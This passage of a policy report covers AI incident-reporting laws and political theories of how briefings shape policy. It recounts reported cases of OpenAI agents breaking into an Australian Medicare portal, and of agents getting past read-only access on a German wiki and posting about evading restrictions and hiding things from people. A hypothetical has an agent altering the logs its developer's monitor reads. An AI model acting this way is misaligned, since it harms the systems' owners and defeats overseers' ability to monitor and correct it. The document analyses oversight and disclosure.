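Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on 3 January. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Jeffries is set to become Speaker. Cantwell is expected to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). She would then decide which of the committee's bills get a vote. Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee and has promised an early hearing on AI risks.

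Some Democrats want a new committee for AI. Lieu privately proposed to House Democratic leaders a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel with members from several standing committees. Jeffries had not ruled it out in October, but in November some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. The House could create the panel in the rules it adopts in January, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains.

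Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee, as did the Center for American Progress in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The think tank wanted the committee to address the danger of AI systems automating AI research. But on 1 December Schumer defeated Van Hollen to remain the Senate Democrats' leader, and Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

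More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. After an incident, the caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. This could get facts to members faster than a select committee would, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

How the new majority handles Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act will help show whether Congress lacked information or votes. The bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If the House passes something close to it in early 2027, before new hearings have produced much evidence, control of the agenda was the main constraint there. If Democratic leaders wait for a select committee and its findings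 change the bill or win over former opponents, information mattered more than the events of 2026 suggest. If Democrats can't agree among themselves, neither explanation is enough.

Legislation will be harder to pass in the Senate, where Democrats will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, even if they all vote together. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and, with every member voting, 31 in the House. The new Congress will also be an imperfect test of whether information changes policy, because Democrats gain the votes and the power to subpoena company records on the same day. More than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, which gives members of both parties a reason to act apart from any briefing.

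## Laws that oblige developers to inform governments

Members of Congress learned about the Hugging Face attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. A law can require disclosure, so that governments depend less on companies' goodwill or offers of briefings. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws. Supporters of mandatory disclosure can cite two other incidents from 2026 in which governments or the public learned late what OpenAI's agents had done.

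### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards that public models usually have, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

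Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November at a senator's request. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

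The news therefore reached the Prime Minister's office about 92 days after the breach. OpenAI had not found the breach for up to 54 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. For the last nine days, part of the Australian government knew but the Prime Minister's office did not. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the 29-day period.

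Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

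Kwon said OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He promised that the company would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. It had just told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The quicker notice suggests that the earlier delay was avoidable, although OpenAI had also begun monitoring its training runs in real time, which made the later hack easier to spot.

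The Australian government set up a task force and began considering mandatory reporting, which Kwon said OpenAI would support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI regulation earlier in the year, so Australia might have tightened its rules anyway. But the breach is the most likely reason ministers were considering mandatory reporting, which they have not adopted so far.

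### The hijacked German forum

In May and June, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki forum about programming. They were supposed to have read-only access, but found a way to post through a web request. They left over 18,000 posts, in which they discussed how to get around restrictions and hide things from people, according to LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026).

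The public learned of this on 4 September from outside researchers and a Reuters report. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026), which relays Reuters. Four people told Reuters that some employees, including legal advisers, had opposed a wider investigation of such activity. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said it had disclosed relevant incidents.

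### What the laws require

The three American laws have nearly identical definitions. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they require a report of a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury
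- a catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act describes the reporting duty only briefly, and a voluntary code of practice adds the details. Companies that haven't signed the code must still obey the Act.

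| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
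| Trigger | A critical safety incident | As in California | As in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | As in New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
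| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

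California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws allow fines only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller companies face no penalty under them for ignoring the reporting duty. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

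New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The law firm bulletin *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's approach. The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in January 2028, but the clause on incidents has no start date of its own.

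The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified under any of the American laws, because nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to officials in New York by 15 August and in California by 27 August, both well before it emailed Australia. But none of these reporting duties requires a developer to notify the organisation its model attacked.

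### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company called Alder sells a large model in America and Europe and has signed the EU code. On 1 March 2027, an agent running on an experimental version of the model breaks into the records of a hospital group with sites in Fresno and Lyon. It alters the logs that Alder's monitoring software reads, so no alarm sounds. Alder's engineers find out on 10 March. As far as they know, nobody has been hurt.

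In California, the case would go as follows:

1. On 10 March Alder checks the four kinds of incident. Nobody has touched the model's weights, there is no known injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion. But the agent did deceive its developer. Alder therefore has to decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.
2. If Alder decides that it does, it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by 25 March. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally.
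3. If Alder decides that it does not, it files no incident report. It must still send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and one of these might mention the agent.
4. On 20 March the hospital tells Alder that a nurse in Fresno relied on an altered record and gave a patient a harmful dose. Loss of control has now caused an injury, so Alder must report by 4 April whatever it decided earlier. If other records may be wrong too, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

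The office has to review Alder's report. The office or the Attorney General can then choose to send it to the Legislature, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision that lets them pass on reports does not mention the summaries on internal use. The Legislature is sure to get only the office's yearly report, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Legislators might therefore learn in January 2028 that a developer had lost control of a model, without finding out that the developer was Alder or that the victim was a hospital.

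In the EU, Alder would have less room to decide:

1. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Alder must therefore send the AI Office a first report by 15 March, without waiting for an injury.
2. It then has to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If Alder resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June.
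3. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and the company's corrections.

The Commission would know far more than California's emergency office, and probably sooner. The European Parliament might know nothing, because the Commission has no general duty to forward individual reports to it. Its members could question the Commission, but they would first need a reason to. Legislators in both places would most likely hear from the hospital or a journalist.

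New York's law gives legislators slightly more. Its office must send a yearly report to the governor and eight legislators: the leader of each party in each chamber, and the senior member from each party on two technology committees. The report can include recommended changes to the law as well as the anonymised incidents. The first report is due in 2028.

### Reports received so far

By 7 September 2026, OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report on the hijacked German website. According to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about their planned measures. He would not say when the report had arrived. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission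 was also investigating the incident, and that Regnier noted it had gained new powers over AI providers in August. Those powers include demanding information from developers.

The missing date would help show whether the reporting duty worked. If OpenAI reported before 4 September, the duty worked at least partly, because the Commission knew before the public did. If it reported over the following weekend, the researchers and journalists probably forced the disclosure, and the EU rules added only paperwork. If the incident was serious enough to count, a report that late would also have missed the code's longest deadline, because OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks.

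In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents to the state's emergency office, Cal OES, through a secure portal. The office describes the portal in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* but does not give the number of reports it has received. Its first yearly report is due from January 2027, but it may reveal little. If developers reported two incidents in the first year, officials might leave out most of the details because readers could easily guess which companies were involved.

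OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed far more than these regimes have so far made public. It told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching for others.

### Objections and replies

Under each of these laws, the developer decides whether an incident qualifies and describes it in its own words. A company that would rather not report its agent's deception can conclude that the deception did not raise catastrophic risk.

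Defenders of the laws can reply that lying is risky, because California and New York both ban false statements about catastrophic risk and California also protects some whistleblowers. Members of the public can also file reports, as the researchers who found the German posts could have done if the victim had been Californian. But the bans exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, which will often include borderline judgements about risk. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

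The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* offers a better way to detect unreported incidents by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. An auditor who compares the developer's safety plan with its internal records could find an incident that the developer chose not to report. However, the audit covers the safety plan and published disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in a different part of the Act, so a narrow audit could miss such an incident.

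Critics complain that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm (CalMatters, 2025). Those are serious problems, but a law about catastrophes doesn't have to cover them. The gaps in what the law does cover are harder to defend. If spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe, and by then the warning would be useless. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that developers must report within five days.

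OpenAI's experience suggests that officials could manage a moderately broader reporting trigger. Defenders of narrow triggers, including California's working group, usually argue that broad ones would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. But OpenAI's review of billions of agent runs identified just over 100 organisations, so a duty to report each time an agent enters somebody else's computer without permission might have produced about 100 reports from one very large company in an unusually bad year.

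None of the incident duties clearly covers a dangerous ability that a company discovers in testing. If a Californian developer found before release that its model could hack banks, as Anthropic found with Mythos, it would have no "incident" to report. The closest substitute in the state laws is the summaries on internal use. In New York the office must agree to the schedule for them, whereas in California the developer can set any reasonable schedule itself. The EU Act applies to models on the European market, so a company could argue that it has no duty to report on a model it has never released.

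The reports could help an attacker, because they may describe a flaw that nobody has repaired or a successful way to evade monitoring. All three states exempt them from public records requests, and California restricts access to the summaries on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Both precautions are reasonable, but they prevent outside researchers from checking whether the office understood a report or acted on it. California could partly address this by publishing a description of each incident once the developer and the victim have fixed the flaw.

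Finally, a report is useful only if somebody competent reads it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the agency then took several more days to confirm the flaw. It is unclear how many people in California's emergency office can judge whether a model deceived its developer. New York has planned more carefully, requiring large developers to pay the running costs of its new office, which can also write further reporting rules.

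California could even stop receiving reports, because it may accept federal rules in place of its own even if they require developers to report only to the federal government. If the White House task force turned its planned notifications into a formal standard that qualified, a company could comply with California's law without sending the state anything. New York's legislators anticipated this problem and required developers to send the state a copy of each report they make to the federal government, at the same time.

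## Theories of when information changes policy

A competent official can read an incident report and not act on it. Political scientists and economists have several theories about when information changes what governments do. The five below lead to different predictions about briefings on AI, though more than one can be true of the same case.

### Missing knowledge

The simplest explanation is that politicians fail to act on a danger because they don't know about it. If so, a briefing should most affect the people who knew least, work across party lines, and lead to action soon afterwards.

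This explanation best fits the Medicare breach. Nobody in the Australian government could repair the portal or warn the Prime Minister until OpenAI sent its email, and within weeks ministers were considering mandatory reporting. The explanation is weakest for Congress after the Hugging Face attack, since members could read METR's findings but Congress passed no law.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, doubt that politicians are usually short of information. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies have good reason to supply it, because a competitor will if they don't. They quote the political scientist Richard Hall, who called policy information "abundant, perhaps embarrassingly rich, on Capitol Hill".

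Competitors can inform Congress about most issues in the public debate over AI, but they can't tell it what a developer's unreleased model did in an internal test. Missing knowledge is therefore a good explanation for slow responses to hidden incidents, but a poor one for the lack of a law on dangers that newspapers discuss every day.

### Interested speakers

The people who know most about a danger usually want something from the politicians they brief. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed speaker and a decision-maker who want somewhat different things. The speaker faces no direct penalty for lying, and the decision-maker can't check what the speaker says. In the model, the speaker can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The decision-maker can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

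Suppose the danger from a new model lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A minister wants the government's response to match the danger. A tester knows the danger but always wants a response 5 points stronger. For each, a response gets worse with the square of its distance from the one they want.

Exact numbers won't work if the tester wants a stronger response than the minister would choose. If the minister believed them, a tester who found a danger of 40 but wanted a response of 45 would report 45. The minister would learn to subtract 5, the tester would start adding 10, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. Rough categories are more stable because the smallest possible exaggeration, moving up one category, would overshoot the response the tester wants by too much. Suppose the minister responds at 7 to "low", at 30 to "medium" and at 73 to "high". The same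 tester truthfully reports "medium", because 30 is closer to 45 than 73 is.

The size of each category follows from a simple condition. At the border between two categories, the tester must be equally satisfied with either response, or the tester would gain by moving the border. The minister responds at the midpoint of each category, so each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the gap in preferences, here 20 points. Three ranges of about 13, 33 and 53 points fill the scale. A fourth won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule. On a scale of 100 points, N categories are possible only if

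2 × gap × N × (N − 1) < 100.

| Gap in preferred response | Most categories possible | Ranges | Typical error in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | From 0–2 up to 74–100 | 6 points |
| 5 points | 3 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 13 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100 | 29 points |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. With a gap of 25 points, the minister learns nothing from the tester and always responds at 50.

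The ranges are widest at the end of the scale the speaker favours. For a speaker who wanted a response 5 points weaker, they would be 0–53, 53–87 and 87–100. "High" narrows the danger to a 13-point range when it comes from this reluctant speaker, but only to a 53-point range when it comes from the eager tester.

Listeners can also ignore everyone, however small the gap. If the minister never listens, the tester has no reason to choose words carefully, and the minister is right to ignore careless words.

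The model implies that politicians discount what interested speakers tell them, and that claims politicians can't check reveal little beyond which side the speaker is on. The Senate's forum on "doomsday scenarios" fits this well. Nobody could check the participants' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and Stuart Russell linked the estimates of zero to financial interests. The coronavirus briefing of January 2020 fits worst, because the officials had no obvious wish to mislead senators, and at least one outside expert also thought the outbreak might be contained. The model also assumes that the speaker knows the truth, which AI developers often don't.

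Talking can also change what people do even if they learn nothing about the danger. Dean imagines villagers who each decide whether to join a hunt that succeeds only if everyone takes part. Each villager knows how burdensome hunting would be for them, but not for the others. If they can't talk, nobody hunts. If they first announce "yes" or "no", they can hunt whenever everyone says yes, and nobody gains by lying. Legislators who don't want to back an unusual cause alone are in a similar position. This may be one reason ControlAI's recruitment sped up once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed.

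### Help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste of effort if their main aim were to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that legislators mostly lack the capacity to use information, rather than the information itself. They care about more issues than they have time for. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can analyse a policy for them, find out what their colleagues plan to do or draft an amendment.

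Suppose a campaign group writes a speech that a senator was going to give anyway, saving her aide ten hours. She might put two of those hours into AI and eight into farm policy. But if the group offers to help draft an AI bill on the condition that her aide works on it too, she shifts staff time to AI from other issues. Hall and Deardorff compare this second arrangement to a matching grant, in which the recipient also has to contribute, and think it describes lobbying more realistically.

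If briefings work by helping policymakers who already agree with the group giving them, they should make those allies more active and leave opponents' positions unchanged. The theory also predicts that groups without money or votes to offer will still get meetings, because their help is valuable.

ControlAI's work with Alex Sobel fits Hall and Deardorff's theory best. He had already signed the group's statement when it helped him draft his amendment and then wrote his bill. Its approaches to legislators it didn't know fit less well, because Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to seldom approach uncommitted legislators. Those who signed after a first meeting may already have been sympathetic and lacked the time to look into the subject, but ControlAI's published figures can't show whether this is true.

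The White House's response to Mythos is the worst fit for Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help their allies do what they already want to do. Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration, and its warning did more than save officials time on something they already wanted to do. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes change minds, but think this is relatively uncommon.

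Helping allies in the legislature can matter even when no bill has a chance of passing. *What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) applies the same idea to legislators' challenges to government agencies, which take a lot of work and bring little reward. A briefing that gives a senator good questions makes it easier to write a letter challenging an agency.

### Attention and timing

Information may also change policy only when the timing is right. The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known version of this idea in 1984, after studying US federal policymaking. He thought major change needs three things at once: attention to a problem, a workable proposal, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt it (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*).

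Political attention can shift overnight, but experts and officials may spend years criticising a proposal and trimming its cost before it becomes acceptable. A crisis leaves too little time to start from nothing, so advocates prepare proposals in advance and wait for an opportunity, though most opportunities pass before anyone uses them.

Jones and Baumgartner explain why attention jumps with a model in which policymakers follow many indicators and give each one a weight. Suppose a minister rates reports about rogue AI agents at 8 out of 10 for seriousness but gives them a weight of only 0.05, so they add 0.4 to her overall sense of urgency. If a dramatic incident raises the weight to 0.5, the same reports add 4, although their content has not changed. Similarly, US policymakers had plenty of information about problems at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs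 of the abuse came out.

Jones and Baumgartner examined yearly changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003. They found many more tiny changes, and more enormous ones, than a bell curve would contain. They would expect roughly a bell curve if officials weighed many indicators steadily. The finding is good evidence that governments tend to react in bursts, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause, because rules that let a few opponents block a change can also keep a policy unchanged until the pressure becomes overwhelming.

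If timing matters this much, many measures that governments adopt after an event should be older than the event. DNA screening is the best example, since experts had recommended it for decades before Biden included it in his order on AI. Britain's testing institute also fits. The government first funded its predecessor mainly to build up British AI capability, which matches Kingdon's observation that solutions often begin as answers to a different problem.

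SB 53 fits the theory worst, at least if we expect information to change policy only after a dramatic event. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", but this window opened without a disaster, because Newsom had vetoed one bill and asked for advice on what to do instead.

Politicians can also see different problems in the same event. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that people can think about the same problem in more than one way. A legislator might treat the Hugging Face attack as a computer break-in, one company's negligence or a loss of control, and each interpretation suggests a different law.

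Kingdon's theory is also hard to prove wrong, because its defenders can explain any failure afterwards by pointing to a missing condition. Congress had a dramatic event and several bills in 2026 but passed nothing, and a defender can say that the political motive was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis recognise that the metaphor is hard to turn into precise claims about causes. They cite a count of 311 applications of the theory between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but few of these stay close to Kingdon's original concepts. A fair test would require researchers to say in advance which condition is missing and what would supply it.

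### Party loyalty and unwelcome evidence

People often examine evidence more harshly when they dislike its implications, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A politician may also believe a warning but not act on it because the party would punish them. Both can produce the same vote, but if the cause is motivated reasoning, the politician's beliefs should barely change after a briefing. If it is party incentives, politicians should express concern but do little until their leader changes position, and then many should act at around the same time.

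Lester Milbrath wrote in 1963 that "most members of Congress hear what they want to hear" (quoted in Hall and Deardorff). Hall and Deardorff offer the more charitable explanation that busy legislators listen to people who share their aims because they can trust them without much checking. A preference for like-minded sources therefore doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

Congress in 2026 is the case that best fits the party-incentives explanation. Leading Republicans expressed concern, but supporting a law risked angering a president who opposed one. There is less evidence of motivated reasoning, because nobody measured members' beliefs before and after they heard about the attack. Senators who read the Iraq estimate drew opposite conclusions, but that is not clear evidence of motivated reasoning, because the agencies disagreed in the document itself and a careful reader could have reached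 either conclusion.

Party loyalty doesn't explain Trump's actions on DNA screening well. He revoked Biden's order on AI but then asked for screening in his own order. That order was about dangerous pathogen research, which may have made this easier because his supporters didn't have to defend Biden's AI policy.

### What makes a briefing credible

Developers, campaigners, government agencies and opponents of regulation all have preferences about policy, so listeners should treat them all with the same caution. In Crawford and Sobel's model, bias means only that the speaker and listener prefer different responses, so a completely sincere speaker can still be biased.

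| Source | What it may gain | Claim to check hardest | Claim against its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Investment and contracts if their models seem powerful, lighter rules if they seem safe | That no other model is as capable, or that their safeguards are enough | That their own model caused harm, as OpenAI told Australia |
| Safety advocates | Donations, recruits and the laws they want | That catastrophe is close, or that only a ban would help | That a danger is smaller than they had feared |
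| Testing and intelligence agencies | Larger budgets and new powers | That a threat is outgrowing their resources | That a model failed a test of a dangerous ability, as UK AISI first reported of Mythos and "Cooling Tower" |
| Opponents of regulation | Lower costs, or a state with fewer powers | That a danger is remote, or that any rule would help China win | That a particular danger needs a binding rule |

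Verification is the most reliable remedy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which claims can't be verified with models, developed by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. When speakers can't lie, their silence can be revealing. Suppose five developers have safety results that outsiders can check, and the safest publishes its results. Legislators then assume that each of the other four is no safer than the average of those four, so the second safest gains by publishing too. This continues until only the least safe developer is silent, and legislators can infer that its results are the worst.

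The pressure to publish works only if legislators know the results exist. They often don't know what tests a company has run, so the company can withhold results without looking suspicious. A law requiring every developer to run and report the same tests would largely solve this problem. Penalties for false statements, like those in California and New York, also help by discouraging companies from lying.

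Reputation also encourages honesty. According to Hall and Deardorff, lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress. But reputation works better for claims about last week's test results than for predictions about 2035. It also does little in closed sessions, where nobody outside hears what the speaker claimed.

Listeners can learn a lot from sources with opposing interests. Suppose the danger is 50 on the earlier scale. A speaker who wants a response 5 points stronger would say "high", meaning 47–100, and one who wants it 5 points weaker would say "low", meaning 0–53. A minister who heard both could place the danger between 47 and 53. This assumes that each speaker ignores the other, but in reality they might adjust what they say. Both must also know the facts, and sometimes only the developer does. Several companies that all want lighter rules are closer to one source than to several. The same applies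 to organisations that work together, as RAND, Gryphon and Anthropic did to some extent in 2023.

Statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason that "high" is more precise when it comes from a speaker reluctant to say it. But the listener has to know all of the speaker's interests. Anthropic's warning about Mythos looked like an admission that its product was dangerous, but the company also stood to gain from having a model that the government needed. Giving up valuable equity to speak out is good evidence that an employee is sincere, though a sincere person can still be wrong.

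### Whether briefings can make policy worse

Briefings can do harm even when every speaker is honest. A vivid demonstration can alarm officials so much that they give one danger far more weight than the evidence supports and use whatever measure is most readily available. According to Axios's sources, something like this happened when officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

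The industry or a campaign could also gain too much control over policy, a risk known as capture. If lobbying works mainly by helping allies, the groups with the most staff can help the most legislators. Using that help also takes time in legislators' offices, so an aide who spends a month on AI catastrophes has less time for other work. This supports Deborah Raji's worry about the attention given to speculative disasters.

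Secrecy makes both problems harder to correct. A company could tell a defence committee that its model is powerful and a consumer committee that it is limited, and neither committee would know what the other had been told. Outside experts can't point out mistakes in a presentation they never saw.

In Sobel and Crawford's model, a listener who understands the speaker's interests can't lose on average by listening, because ignoring the speaker is always an option. In the example with a 5-point gap, listening cuts the minister's typical error from 29 points to 13. This suggests that a briefing does harm only if the listener misjudges the speaker's interests, overreacts, or wants something that is bad for the public, all of which are common in politics.

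Without briefings, politicians would still make decisions, based on news reports, party advice and conversations with whichever lobbyists they met. Ending organised briefings would probably hurt outsiders more than companies, because British ministers already meet the industry far more often than other groups, and most of those meetings would presumably continue.

These replies are convincing for a briefing where an informed opponent can answer and staff can check the claims afterwards. They are much weaker for a closed session shortly before a vote, where one side makes claims that nobody present can test. Many senators were in roughly that position before the Iraq war, when they relied on officials' summaries. Hosts can reduce the danger by asking speakers to put their main claims in writing, inviting a critic, and publishing the claims when it is safe. Legislators can also put an expiry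 date on any emergency measure that follows, so that they must review the evidence again after the alarm has passed.
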